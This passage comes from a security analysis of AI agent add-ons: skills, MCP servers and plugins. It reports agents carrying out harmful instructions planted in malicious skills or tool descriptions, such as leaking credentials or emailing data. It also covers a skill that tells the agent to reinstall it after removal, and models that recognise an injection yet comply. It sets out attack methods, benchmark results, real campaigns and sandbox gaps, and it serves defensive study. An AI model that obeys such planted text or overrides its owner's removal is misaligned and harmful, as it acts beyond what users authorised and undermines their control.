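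Another difference is that an agent is supposed to follow some of the text that outsiders write. Hardy's users supplied a file name, whereas a skill exists to supply instructions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) points out that a defence that strictly separated data from instructions would stop skills from working.

Qu and colleagues allow for this in a property they call *instruction integrity*. Every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, but if the user has explicitly told the agent to follow some outside content, actions within the scope of that delegation count as authorised. For example, a PDF skill's instruction to extract text from a contract is within scope, but an instruction to email the contract to a stranger is not. But users rarely state the scope, so the agent has to guess it.

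A malicious skill therefore falls somewhere between a confused deputy and a Trojan horse. The user chose to install it, just as the administrator chose to install a printer driver from a stranger's website. But when the harmful instructions are in the skill's text, the agent carries them out itself and could have declined.

Text can also mislead an agent without containing any instruction. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers and reads one that praises itself. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the paper, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's verdict. If δ is added text that doesn't change the right answer, such as the self-praise, then a sound agent should satisfy

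*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where *d* ⊕ δ is the paper with the text added. This is close to what Rajani and colleagues call implicit designation. Every call the agent makes may be one that the user wanted, and only the verdict is wrong.

### Early benchmarks

MCPTox, the first large test of tool poisoning, used 1,348 malicious cases on 45 real MCP servers, according to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). The 20 agent setups generally failed to resist the attacks, and the more capable models were often easier to exploit. One plausible reason is that they were better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

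By early 2026, the success rate of attacks through skills differed widely between models. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that attacks in the Skill-Inject benchmark succeeded in 7–17% of cases on Claude Opus 4.5 and in 57–83% on Google's Gemini models.

### AgentTrap

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, May 2026) is a broader test of what agents do with a malicious skill once someone has installed it. It has 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. In each task, the user makes an ordinary request, such as editing a slide deck or drafting an email, and the agent has a skill for that kind of work.

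Ten of the malicious tasks use skills from ClawHub. The researchers built the other 81 by adding a harmful step to popular harmless skills. The 16 types of harm include leaking data, adding hidden recipients and changing settings that later sessions rely on. Everything ran in a sandbox with fake credentials and recipients.

The researchers defined in advance what counted as a successful attack in each task. They counted an attack as blocked only if the agent reached the harmful step and then refused it or made it harmless.

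They tested eight models with a minimal set of tools, and six of the eight also inside an existing agent product. The numbers below are out of 91 malicious tasks:

| Model | Succeeded, minimal tools | Blocked, minimal tools | Agent product | Succeeded in product | Blocked in product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | 5 | – | – | – |
| GLM 5.1 | 73 | 10 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 58 | 1 | – | – | – |
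| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 | 0 | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 |
| Tencent HY3 Preview | 48 | 1 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43 | 0 | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | 27 | 1 | Claude Code | 72 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 30 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 |

The table leaves out GLM 5.1 and HY3 Preview in OpenClaw. The researchers found those runs unstable and don't rely on them, and each model's published counts add up to 100 tasks instead of 91.

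Only Sonnet 4.6 blocked a large share of the attacks. Inside Claude Code, it blocked more attacks, but more also succeeded, because it reached the harmful step more often. A low number of successful attacks can therefore mean that the agent didn't get far in its task. Haiku's jump from 27 to 72 is especially hard to interpret because 56 of its 91 runs with minimal tools were inconclusive.

Sonnet's caution led it to refuse 5 of the 50 harmless tasks when it had minimal tools, though it refused none of them in Claude Code.

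Agents did worst when the harmful step looked like normal setup work, such as changing a configuration file or connecting a service. They did better when the skill contained hidden or encoded instructions, which several agents recognised as suspicious.

AgentTrap measures more than confused deputies. In some tasks the harm is in a helper script, so the agent runs a Trojan horse, as it did with the ransomware in the GIF converter. The totals don't separate these tasks from those where the text alone misleads the model. They also don't show how common malicious skills are, because AgentTrap's tasks are spread by design across all 16 types of harm.

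Zhuang and colleagues also tested whether scanning the skills beforehand would have caught the attacks. The best existing scanner flagged 50 of the 91 malicious tasks, and the antivirus service VirusTotal flagged none. A language model with instructions written by the researchers flagged 80, along with 2 of the 50 harmless tasks. The same team designed most of the attacks, so the model might do less well on attacks designed by others.

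### Newer measurements

*MMSkillRisk* (September 2026) tests newer models on 108 cases with malicious skills. When the malicious instruction was plain text in the skill file, the attack succeeded in 59.3% of cases for GPT-5.6-sol in Codex, 14.8% for Kimi K3 in Codex, and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Across all nine combinations of model and agent product, the rate was 26.7%.

The success rate rose to 43.1% when the researchers put the instruction inside one of the skill's teaching images, for example as a note on a screenshot, and the skill file only directed the agent to the image. When they removed that direction, the success rate for Kimi K3 in Codex fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The agent mostly treated the same words as background unless the skill's own instructions gave them authority.

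Users may not notice these attacks. With GPT-5.6-sol, the agent both completed the user's task and carried out the attack in 72.2% of the image cases.

Shaikh and Montaruli report the most extensive recent results for MCP servers in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). In July 2026 they ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in each of 12 setups. Eleven setups used different frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, and the other used OpenAI's interface without a framework. Each agent had access to a legitimate server, a malicious server and a folder with a planted secret.

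The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that gave a valid result. Most of these successes were calls directed at the attacker, and the secret verifiably reached the researchers' server in only 12.1% of them. That figure is low largely because many calls went to a dummy tool that recorded the request without sending anything.

The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the twelve setups had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and none checked tool descriptions for malicious instructions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it doesn't allow two tools with the same name to be loaded, which happened to stop 14 of the scenarios.

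Shaikh and Montaruli also tried a simple scanner for tool descriptions. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine contained legitimate instructions for the model to use a different tool in certain cases. Instructions are hard to filter out because harmless descriptions contain them too.

### Who should prevent it

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain answered that its library is expected to pass on a server's information unchanged. On descriptions that change after approval, the maintainers of the MCP software development kit said that the host should review tool calls. Microsoft replied that the attacker must already control the server, and that its AutoGen documentation describes MCP servers as trusted.

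Microsoft's argument resembles OpenClaw's position on plugins. It is fairly convincing for a local server without a sandbox, which can read the user's files anyway, but a poisoned description still gives the server a way to use other accounts the agent is connected to.

The argument is much weaker for a remote server, which can reach the user's files only through the agent. A user who connects one for weather forecasts has not given it access to anything else, and calling it "trusted" can reasonably mean only that the user trusts it to report the weather.

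### Do better-trained models resist?

There is good evidence, though, that the problem will shrink as developers train models to ignore such text. In the tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, the attacks succeeded in 0.4% of runs with Claude Fable 5, 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.9% with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for two older Claude models. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) also found that newer models resisted misleading tool descriptions somewhat better on average, but they were no better at resisting attacks on the way tools are registered.

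But newer models aren't always more resistant. The attacks succeeded 43.7% of the time against Mistral Large 3 and 21.6% of the time against its predecessor. The rate was 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro, the worst of the 18 models. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than their size or age.

A model can also recognise an attack and still carry it out. In 4 of the 10 runs where an attack on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, the model described the text as a prompt injection but still made the call the attacker wanted.

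The low rates come from fixed sets of attacks based on published techniques, which the models may have seen in training. A real attacker can adapt an attack to its target. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant, fewer than 1% of fixed attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to the assistant succeeded 96.7% of the time.

Repeated attempts can also raise an attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which has since been superseded. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

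Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose an email asks the agent to pay a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If this is true, the agent should pay. But an attacker can write the same sentence, and an agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore genuine approvals.

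The argument assumes that the agent can't check the claim. It often could, for example by asking the head of department, but every check makes the agent slower and less useful.

There are signs that current models are weakest here. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about those models, notes that they resist prompt injection better than before, but lists Mythos 5.1's acceptance of authorisation claims it cannot verify as a relative weakness.

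Training against prompt injection may make this worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with a version of it trained to resist injected instructions. The user had asked only for a summary of some emails, but the emails claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. The original model wrongly sent a reply in 54.0% of cases and the retrained one in 88.2%. This result comes from one older model and may not hold for others.

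The same attacks succeeded about half the time on one model and almost never on another, so the choice of model matters a great deal. But these rates are only for known attacks, and a new attack could succeed more often. Hardy's capabilities give stronger protection, because a user without the right to write to BILL can't write to it, whatever file name they try.

### A consent flaw in MCP proxies

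The Model Context Protocol guidance uses "confused deputy" for a different flaw that does not depend on a model misreading text. It concerns *proxy servers*, which connect many clients to another company's service, such as online storage. The proxy may use one fixed identity with that company for all its clients. The company asks the user for consent once and may then remember the answer for that identity. It can't see which client is behind a later request, so a client that the user never approved may benefit from the consent given for another. This fits Hardy's definition well, because the proxy has a standing with the company that the new client lacks, and its request doesn't show which client it is acting for.

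To fix this, the proxy must record consent separately for each client. Before it forwards a request to the company, it must check whether the user has approved that particular client. If not, it must show its own consent page, which names the client and lists the access requested. The proxy must also send the result only to the exact address that the client registered. These checks can work reliably because each client has its own identifier, which the proxy can use to tell which client made the request. A language model has no equally reliable way to identify who wrote the text in its context.

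## What signature checking does and does not fix

Roland also considered keeping add-on drivers and having the smartcard service check each driver's signature before loading it. The service could either accept only drivers signed with the same key as the service, or accept drivers signed with any key on a list stored on the phone's system partition, which apps cannot change. Some phones already had a similar file that controlled which apps could use Google's internal interface to soldered-in secure elements.

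If the service accepted only drivers signed with its own key, the manufacturer would have to sign every outside driver. If that key were also the platform's key, an outside driver could then request the platform's signature permissions for its own app.

A separate list avoids this, because a listed key would count only for loading drivers. But changing the system partition normally takes a firmware update. A new driver maker would have to wait for one, and if a listed key were stolen, everyone else would have to wait for the manufacturer to remove it the same way.

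Either version would have stopped Roland's test app, which had no approved signature. Unknown developers could not have chosen what the service ran, so it would no longer have been a confused deputy when it loaded a driver. But Roland warns that code from another app would still run inside the service. An approved driver would inherit all the service's permissions, and an attacker who found a serious flaw in that driver might gain them too.

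### What a check can establish

As on Android, a publisher's signature ties a package to whoever holds the signing key. A *content hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a package's files, and it changes if the files change. A host can *pin* a version by recording its hash and refusing any package that doesn't match. An allowlist entry or a reviewer's signature shows that someone approved the package.

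A package can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a calendar plugin might come from a well-known company and be unchanged since its release, although nobody outside the company has examined it.

None of these checks limits what the code may do after it loads. A publisher can include a list of permissions in a signed package, and the signature shows that nobody has altered the list. The list restricts the code only if the host enforces it.

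The checks also can't show that a package is still acceptable. For that, the host needs *revocation*, which means withdrawing trust from a key, package or version after people have started using it.

### Firefox add-ons

Firefox add-ons once ran with nearly all the browser's rights, so they could read saved passwords, open the user's files and change almost any part of the browser. Mozilla announced in February 2015 that it would require add-ons to be signed. Firefox 43 enforced this by default from December 2015, and in August 2016 Firefox 48 removed the option to turn it off in ordinary releases.

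Mozilla issues the signatures, and developers must submit every add-on, even one they distribute from their own website. The signature therefore mainly shows that Mozilla accepted the package. The signing requirement made it harder for other programs to slip their own add-ons into the browser. Mozilla can also disable installed add-ons by adding them to a blocklist that Firefox downloads regularly.

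An unsafe add-on could still pass Mozilla's automated checks. In November 2015, Dan Stillman, a developer of the reference manager Zotero, wrote a demonstration add-on that could steal login details, and it passed.

Signing also had drawbacks. People who wanted to run unsigned add-ons permanently had to use a special edition of the browser. In May 2019, a certificate in Mozilla's signing system expired, and Firefox disabled add-ons for users around the world until Mozilla released a fix.

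Mozilla reduced the add-ons' authority in a separate step. In November 2017, Firefox 57 stopped loading the old full-privilege add-ons and accepted only WebExtensions. These are limited to the functions Mozilla provides and must declare many of the permissions they need. Many popular add-ons stopped working because the new interface had no equivalent for what they did. Restricting add-ons this way probably did more than signing to limit the damage from a bad one. But Mozilla still requires signatures, because an add-on with permission to read every web page can steal whatever the user types there.

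### LSA protection in Windows

The Local Security Authority (LSA) is a Windows process that checks logins and keeps login secrets in memory. It closely resembles the smartcard service because it loads other companies' modules into itself, including smartcard drivers.

Since Windows 8.1, released in 2013, administrators have been able to turn on *LSA protection*, which makes the process load only modules with a Microsoft signature. Windows also prevents ordinary programs from reading the process's memory or inserting code into it, even if they run with administrator rights. Otherwise, a program with those rights could avoid the signature check by writing its code directly into the process. Microsoft has since turned the protection on by default for many new installations of Windows 11.

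This makes it considerably harder for an intruder to steal other people's logins from a machine. But a company that has written its own password filter, a module that enforces rules for new passwords, must get Microsoft to sign it or do without it. Before turning on the protection, administrators can use Microsoft's audit mode to find out which modules would fail to load.

A signed module can still access everything in the process, as Roland warned about drivers. An attacker who can run code in the Windows kernel can also turn the protection off. Microsoft later moved some secrets out of the process with a feature called Credential Guard.

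LSA needs only a few kinds of module, mostly from established companies, so it is practical for Microsoft to approve each one. Agent marketplaces accept far more add-ons, often from little-known developers.

### OpenClaw's allowlist and install policy

OpenClaw stated in July 2026 that its allowlist bases trust on a plugin's identifier, not on where the code comes from. A workspace plugin could therefore replace a built-in one at that time. OpenClaw is more careful with its built-in plugins. It decides whether to trust them from the manifest and code on disk, so tampering with the installation record can't gain them extra trust.

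An identifier also doesn't show which version of a plugin the owner approved. Suppose an owner reads a calendar plugin's code and adds the plugin to the allowlist. If the author releases a malicious update next month, the update will have the same identifier.

By late October 2026, OpenClaw had several other checks at installation. It trusts its official catalogue and packages from ClawHub, and displays a warning before installing a plugin from any other new source, such as a code repository or the general package index npm. If nobody is present to answer the warning, the installation goes ahead only if the owner has used an option that confirms they trust the source. Updates come from the source the owner already selected, so the decision to trust it effectively covers later versions too.

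The warning is about where the code comes from. OpenClaw has no built-in check that blocks dangerous code during installation, but the operator can supply one through an *install policy*. This is a program of the operator's own that OpenClaw runs after it has fetched the package and before it completes the installation. The program can give one of three answers:

- **Allow:** the installation continues.
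- **Warn:** the installation stops until the operator approves it, which at the command line normally means typing the add-on's name. An automatic installation that has no way to ask stays blocked.
- **Block:** the installation fails, and the option that confirms trust in a source can't override this.

The policy applies to both plugins and skills, including skills from ClawHub. A company could use it to accept only packages that its security team has signed, or only those whose hashes are on a list. This is probably OpenClaw's strongest check on what gets installed, but it only helps owners who write a policy. An approved plugin still has all the Gateway's rights.

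OpenClaw also advises owners to pin exact versions and read the unpacked code before enabling a plugin, but few people who want a calendar plugin will do this.

ClawHub's status as a trusted source is questionable because the ClawHavoc attackers published there. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) describes another weakness. A *scope* is the part of a package's name that indicates its publisher, and squatting means taking a name that people will associate with someone else. A publisher's name is therefore weak evidence of who published a package unless the marketplace checks who may use it.

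ClawHub also displays scan results. For example, its *Google Stitch MCP* page, for a skill that works with Google's design tool Stitch, shows an assessment of the skill's purpose and results from NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector. These are opinions about the skill's content and don't establish who wrote it.

### Identity checks for MCP servers and skills

The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, lets publishers use a name based on a GitHub account or web domain only after they prove that they control that account or domain. An entry can also include a hash of the server's package, which the agent's software is supposed to compare with the file it downloads. These checks make it harder to impersonate a known company, but an attacker can still register a new domain and publish under it.

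GitHub's own registry is more selective. UpGuard, a security company, compared the four most popular registries and found that GitHub's contained only 57 official entries, all from established service providers. UpGuard calls it the best for security, but it had by far the smallest selection.

Most servers are outside collections like this. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OX Security examined 15,465 publicly indexed MCP servers and found no marketplace vetting. Some entries pointed to expired domains. Whoever registers one of these domains next could run a different server at an address that some agents still use, and get a valid web certificate for it. The certificate would show who controls the domain now, but not that the owner has changed. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) had warned that attackers could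 take over harmless servers because registries did not vet them.

Skills have less protection against impersonation. According to ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, skills have no namespaces to reserve names for one publisher, so a malicious skill can use the name of a legitimate one. Anyone can also describe their skill as "verified" or "official", and each marketplace decides whether to police this.

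Remote servers are difficult to pin because their code never reaches the user's machine, but the agent's software can pin what the server sends at the start. *Model Context Protocol*, a page from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a tool that does this by recording a server's configuration and tool descriptions on first use and requiring manual approval for changes. This would catch a weather server that added a malicious instruction to its description after a month, but if the instruction was there from the start, the user would have to notice it. The tool also can't pin the results a server returns, since a weather forecast is supposed to change every day.

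### A dependency that changes after review

Programs often rely on packages written by other people, called dependencies. *Agent Skills Threat Model*, by SafeDep, a company that makes software for checking packages, shows how a skill can use a dependency to get around a review.

The example is a skill that formats code files. Its script needs a package that the attacker controls, but the script doesn't specify a version, so the software that starts it downloads the latest one when the agent runs it. A reviewer who reads and runs the skill finds nothing wrong, because both the script and the current version of the package are harmless. The attacker can publish a malicious version later, and the skill will run it with the agent's permissions.

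A publisher's signature would not have prevented this, because the attacker wrote both the skill and the package and could have signed both. The signatures might have helped investigators afterwards, if someone had linked the signing key to a real person.

A hash of the skill's folder would not have helped either, because nothing in the folder changes. The hash has to cover the dependencies as well. SafeDep recommends that skills pin each dependency to an exact version, but this is optional, and a malicious author will not do it, so the agent runtime or the marketplace would have to refuse any skill with an unpinned dependency.

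Revocation could work quite well here once someone had noticed the attack. If the package index removed the malicious version, scripts that automatically fetched the package again would no longer receive that version. This would protect only people whose agents had not already run it.

### Instructions at an outside address

The second case has no dependency to pin, because the skill sends the agent to a web page. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June on an experiment by AIR, a security company. AIR wrote a skill supposedly for building web pages with Google's Stitch. The skill told the agent to follow the setup instructions at a web address that looked like Stitch's, but AIR controlled the address.

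AIR first submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills that about 36,000 people had starred. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared to share the collection's popularity. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

At first, the address led to Google's real documentation. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill as safe, because they examined only the submitted files. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

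AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed this figure, and AIR was about to launch a marketplace for vetted skills. But the evidence that the method works doesn't rest on this figure alone. The Hacker News notes that other researchers have independently demonstrated the same blind spot in scanners, and that attackers had used the trick for months.

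A publisher's signature would have helped a little if it had made clear to users that the skill came from AIR, not Google. But the collection's maintainers had accepted the skill, so a signature from them would have been genuine and might have made people trust the skill more.

A hash of the skill would have matched throughout, because AIR changed only the external page. A runtime could pin that page too, but it would also reject every legitimate correction to the documentation. Requiring skills to include their instructions in the package would be safer, because any change to them would produce a new version for someone to review.

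Revocation could have protected agents that had not yet read the new page, but only if someone had noticed the swap quickly. The Hacker News recommends rechecking skills whenever something changes. That is hard when the change is on a third-party website and the skill itself stays the same.

Pinning also fails if the agent's software doesn't enforce it properly. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one despite a pinned hash. The agent then installed the replacement automatically. AIR says no marketplace could fix this and users had to update the agent.

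### A copy that turned malicious

The campaign on skills.sh in July 2026 was a real attack. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by the researchers who discovered it, gives the following timeline:

- **2 July:** The attacker registered a GitHub organisation with a name very similar to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's code, including its skills.
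- **5 July:** The copied skills appeared on skills.sh with their first installations. They were still identical to the originals.
- **6 July:** The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository but left the skills alone.
- **11 July:** The attacker added a malicious setup guide to the skills. They were already popular enough to appear on the registry's list of trending skills that day.
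- **2 August:** Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the skills after Zenity reported them.

The guide led agents to run a program that collected passwords and access keys. Agents opened the guide only when they needed to install or start Paperclip, so the main skill files still looked harmless.

According to Zenity Labs, the 1.7 million installations are the total for a family of related skills, though Li and colleagues attribute them to a single skill. The registry's counters don't show how many different people installed the skills, and Zenity Labs does not know the number of victims.

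Here a check on the publisher's identity could have helped a great deal. The attacker could not have signed with the real Paperclip project's key, so a runtime that already knew that key would have rejected the copies. Merely requiring every skill to have *some* valid signature would have achieved little, because the attacker could have signed both the initial copies and the later malicious version with the same new key. Android's check on app updates would also pass, because the update came from the same source.

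A pinned hash would have protected people who installed the skills before 11 July, if their software rejected the changed files. Anyone who installed them later would have pinned the malicious version.

The same attacker also published two infected packages on PyPI, the main index for Python packages. Other researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks after they became malicious. This suggests that active monitoring by outsiders explains much of the difference.

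### Withdrawing trust from installed add-ons

Vercel and GitHub removed the malicious Paperclip skills from their own sites, but Zenity Labs warns that copies of the instructions may remain in other repositories. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, anyone who had installed one of the skills had to remove it by hand.

An agent runtime could improve by adopting a blocklist like Firefox's. It would regularly download a list of revoked skills and refuse to use any that matched. The list would need to identify skills by a hash of their content as well as by name, because people copy skills between repositories. An attacker could still change the hash by editing a few characters, so the list would mostly catch exact copies.

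Deletion is also less reliable when a skill can influence the agent that is supposed to delete it. Zenity (2026) found a skill that told the agent to change its standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if someone removed it. The runtime's own code would have to block the skill, since a model that follows the skill's instructions might undo the removal.

Revocation can't recover passwords that a skill has already sent to an attacker. Zenity Labs advises people to treat the whole machine as compromised if the malicious program ran, and to replace any credentials it could have reached.

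Pinning and revocation can also conflict. Pinning a plugin to an exact version blocks malicious updates but also blocks security fixes, so someone has to review each new version and move the pin.

Sometimes there is no newer version to install. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install MCP servers that their developers have abandoned, because the servers appeared in the models' training data. Some have serious flaws that nobody is fixing. An abandoned server could have a genuine signature and a matching hash and still be unsafe to install. The agent's software would have to check the server's current status before installing it, because the model's information about the package may be years old.

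## Isolation: separate processes and reduced privileges

Roland's preferred remedy is to keep outside drivers without loading their code into the smartcard service. A developer still publishes the driver in an Android app, but the app now offers it as a service with a fixed set of functions, such as opening a connection to the chip or passing on a command. When the smartcard service needs the driver, it sends a message through Binder, Android's channel between programs. The driver runs in its own app's process and also replies through Binder.

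### The SEEK 4.0.0 design

SEEK 4.0.0 works this way, and Giesecke & Devrient invited Roland to review it before its release. The design treats built-in drivers and outside drivers alike, so each one is a separate app package. The company told him that it wanted each component to have as few privileges as possible:

- The smartcard service needs only the right to connect to drivers. It has no direct access to any secure element.
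- The SIM driver needs only the permission to reach the SIM.
- The driver for a soldered-in chip needs only the permission to reach that chip.

The old service on the Nexus 6 had permission to modify the phone state, presumably because its built-in SIM driver needed it to send commands to the card. Every add-on driver gained the permission too, even one for an SD card. In the new design, only the SIM driver's app would need the permission, and an outside developer's driver could not get it.

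A malicious driver can still read and change the commands sent to its own chip, because it relays them. The harm is mostly limited to people who use that chip.

### The defect Roland found in review

The new design created new deputies, because each driver is now a program that has its own permission and takes requests from other programs. The access checks are in the smartcard service, so an app that connected directly to a driver would bypass them.

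Drivers were supposed to prevent this by accepting connections only from callers with the BIND_TERMINAL permission. The smartcard service held this permission, and ordinary apps could not get it. But Roland found that the service also worked with drivers that did not require it. A developer who forgot the restriction might not notice, because the driver would still pass every test. Any app could then have used the driver's access to the chip, making the driver a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

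Roland proposed that the smartcard service reject any driver without the restriction, and Giesecke & Devrient adopted this immediately. A developer who forgets the restriction now finds out as soon as they try the driver with the service. This is more reliable than an instruction in the documentation, which is all that many agent products give add-on developers.

### Separation and reduction

Moving a driver into another app was enough on Android because it gave the driver both its own process and its own user ID, with that app's permissions.

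On an ordinary desktop, a driver started as a child process would keep the user's rights, as a local MCP server does. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) contrast traditional desktop systems with mobile systems, which isolate applications from each other.

To isolate an add-on on a desktop, the host has to run it in a separate process, and someone has to reduce that process's privileges.

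Using only a separate process or only reduced privileges leaves a gap. A notes server that runs in its own process with the user's full rights can open the file where the agent keeps its passwords. If privileges are reduced but the code isn't separated, a plugin can still use whatever its host can access. For example, if an owner runs the whole OpenClaw Gateway in a container, which restricts its view of the machine's files and network, a calendar plugin inside the Gateway can no longer read the owner's tax returns. It can still use the Gateway's chat accounts and provider keys, because the Gateway needs those inside the container and the plugin runs in the same process.

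Running a process under a second user account can reduce its rights, and this method is the closest to what Android does. An operating system can also filter the process's requests to the kernel or hide most of the file system from it. A virtual machine goes further and gives the add-on a separate operating system with its own kernel.

### The Java Security Manager

Java's designers tried to avoid the need for separate processes. Their Security Manager gave different permissions to different pieces of code in one program, which the smartcard service would have needed to load a third-party driver safely.

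*JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, recounts the history of Java's Security Manager. The first version of Java ran applets, small programs that a browser downloaded from websites. The Security Manager refused them access to files and the network but allowed code already on the machine to do anything. In Java 1.2, all code instead started without permissions, and users granted specific permissions to specific packages.

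When code tried to open a file, the Security Manager checked the permissions of all the running code that had led to the request. If an untrusted module asked a trusted library to open a file, the module's lack of permission was enough to block the request. This addressed both problems from the smartcard case, because the module did not inherit the host's authority and could not easily use a trusted library as a deputy.

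Trusted libraries sometimes need their own rights while they serve less trusted code. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley describe a program that asks Java for the current time. The program may have no right to read files, but the library has to read Java's time-zone data to answer. The library therefore had to declare that it was acting with its own permission. More than 1,200 methods in Java had to do this, and more than 1,000 had to check permissions. The developers had to review every change to these methods with permissions in mind.

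Few applications turned the Security Manager on. According to OpenJDK, an application needed a permission for every protected operation it performed, and there was no way to restrict only a few resources. Developers who used a library also had to give their own code the permissions that the library needed. The checks were also slow. Many developers avoided the work of choosing permissions by granting all of them, and Mullan and Buckley report that most applications that turned the Security Manager on did this.

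OpenJDK deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17 and disabled it permanently in Java 24. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* adds that a future release will remove the remaining interface. Mullan and Buckley advise developers to confine Java programs with containers, virtual machines or operating system features instead.

The argument for removal applies only partly to agents. OpenJDK considered malicious remote code a smaller threat than before because Java no longer ran applets, but agents run strangers' code every day. The practical difficulties still apply, because an agent runtime that tried to confine plugins inside its own process would need a check at every function a plugin could misuse, and a single missing check might defeat the confinement.

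WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled code, is a more promising way to confine code within a process. A WebAssembly module can call only the functions that its host gives it, so it can't open a file or a network connection by itself. It also can't read the host's other memory. This is close to the object-capability systems that Miller and colleagues describe, because the module starts with no access and the host decides what to grant. Microsoft's Wassette, released in 2025, runs agent tools as WebAssembly components and lets the user grant each one access to particular files or sites. However, developers have to compile their tools to WebAssembly, and many existing MCP servers depend on libraries that don't work there.

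### Claude Code's sandboxes

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands, which is off by default. When it is on, the operating system limits each command the model runs and every process the command starts. By default, these commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Claude Code normally asks the user before a command connects to a new website.

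The limits on file and network access depend on each other. As Anthropic explained in October 2025, an agent with open network access could leak the user's SSH keys, while one with open file access could tamper with the system to get network access. At that time, sandboxed commands could by default read almost the whole computer. Users can add rules to block reading, for instance of the whole home folder.

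The sandbox would have limited the damage from the GIF converter that delivered ransomware. Claude Code runs a skill's script as a shell command, so the script would have run inside the sandbox. It would normally have needed approval to contact the download site, and it could have encrypted the project folder but not the rest of the disk.

The sandbox doesn't cover local MCP servers. Anthropic states that these servers and hooks run with the user's full access. Turning on the sandbox therefore gives a user no added protection against a notes server written by a stranger.

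Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the settings, the user is asked to approve the retry, another model reviews it, or it runs without either check. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, by default Claude Code runs commands without it. Users and administrators can turn off both behaviours, and anyone who relies on the sandbox for security probably should.

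Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a separate package, the sandbox runtime, that puts the whole Claude Code process, including its MCP servers and hooks, inside one boundary. The package is still a beta preview. It blocks network access except to sites the user allows, and it limits writing to a few folders.

A shared boundary protects the rest of the machine, but it doesn't by itself protect Claude Code from its own MCP servers, which run inside the same boundary. The user can instead run a single MCP server through the same package. This is closer to SEEK 4.0.0, because the server can then have fewer rights than the agent.

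A restricted session can also affect later ones. Claude Code needs to write to its own settings folder, so the session might add a hook or MCP server that runs without restrictions the next time the user starts Claude Code normally. The package blocks some of these changes, and Anthropic advises users to block the rest.

### OpenClaw and other products

OpenClaw also leaves its tool sandbox off by default, according to its *Modes, scope, and backend*. The owner can turn it on for all sessions or for all except the agent's main one, and can run it in Docker, Podman or several other systems. *What gets sandboxed* lists the tools the sandbox covers, such as those for running commands and reading or editing files. The Gateway and the native plugins in its process run outside the sandbox.

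SEEK 4.0.0 moved the add-ons out of the privileged service. OpenClaw instead moves the agent's tool calls out and keeps its most privileged add-ons, native plugins, inside. This may limit the damage when text misleads the model into running a harmful command, but it does not restrict a malicious native plugin.

OpenClaw's documentation from June 2026 describes a stricter approach for one case. If the sandbox is active and the agent runs through Codex, OpenClaw turns off the user's MCP servers for that turn, because they would otherwise start from a process outside the sandbox. The user loses those tools but isn't misled into thinking the servers are confined.

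The owner can also run the entire Gateway in Docker, which OpenClaw describes as complementary to the tool sandbox. The container isolates plugins from the rest of the machine, while the tool sandbox isolates commands from the Gateway.

| Option | Add-on code it restricts | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's shell sandbox | Skill scripts that run as shell commands, but not MCP servers or hooks | No |
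| Claude Code in the sandbox runtime | Skill scripts, local MCP servers and hooks | No |
| Claude Code in a container or the user's own virtual machine | Skill scripts, local MCP servers and hooks | No |
| Claude Code cloud session | Everything in the session, which runs in a virtual machine | Yes, but the user has to choose a cloud session |
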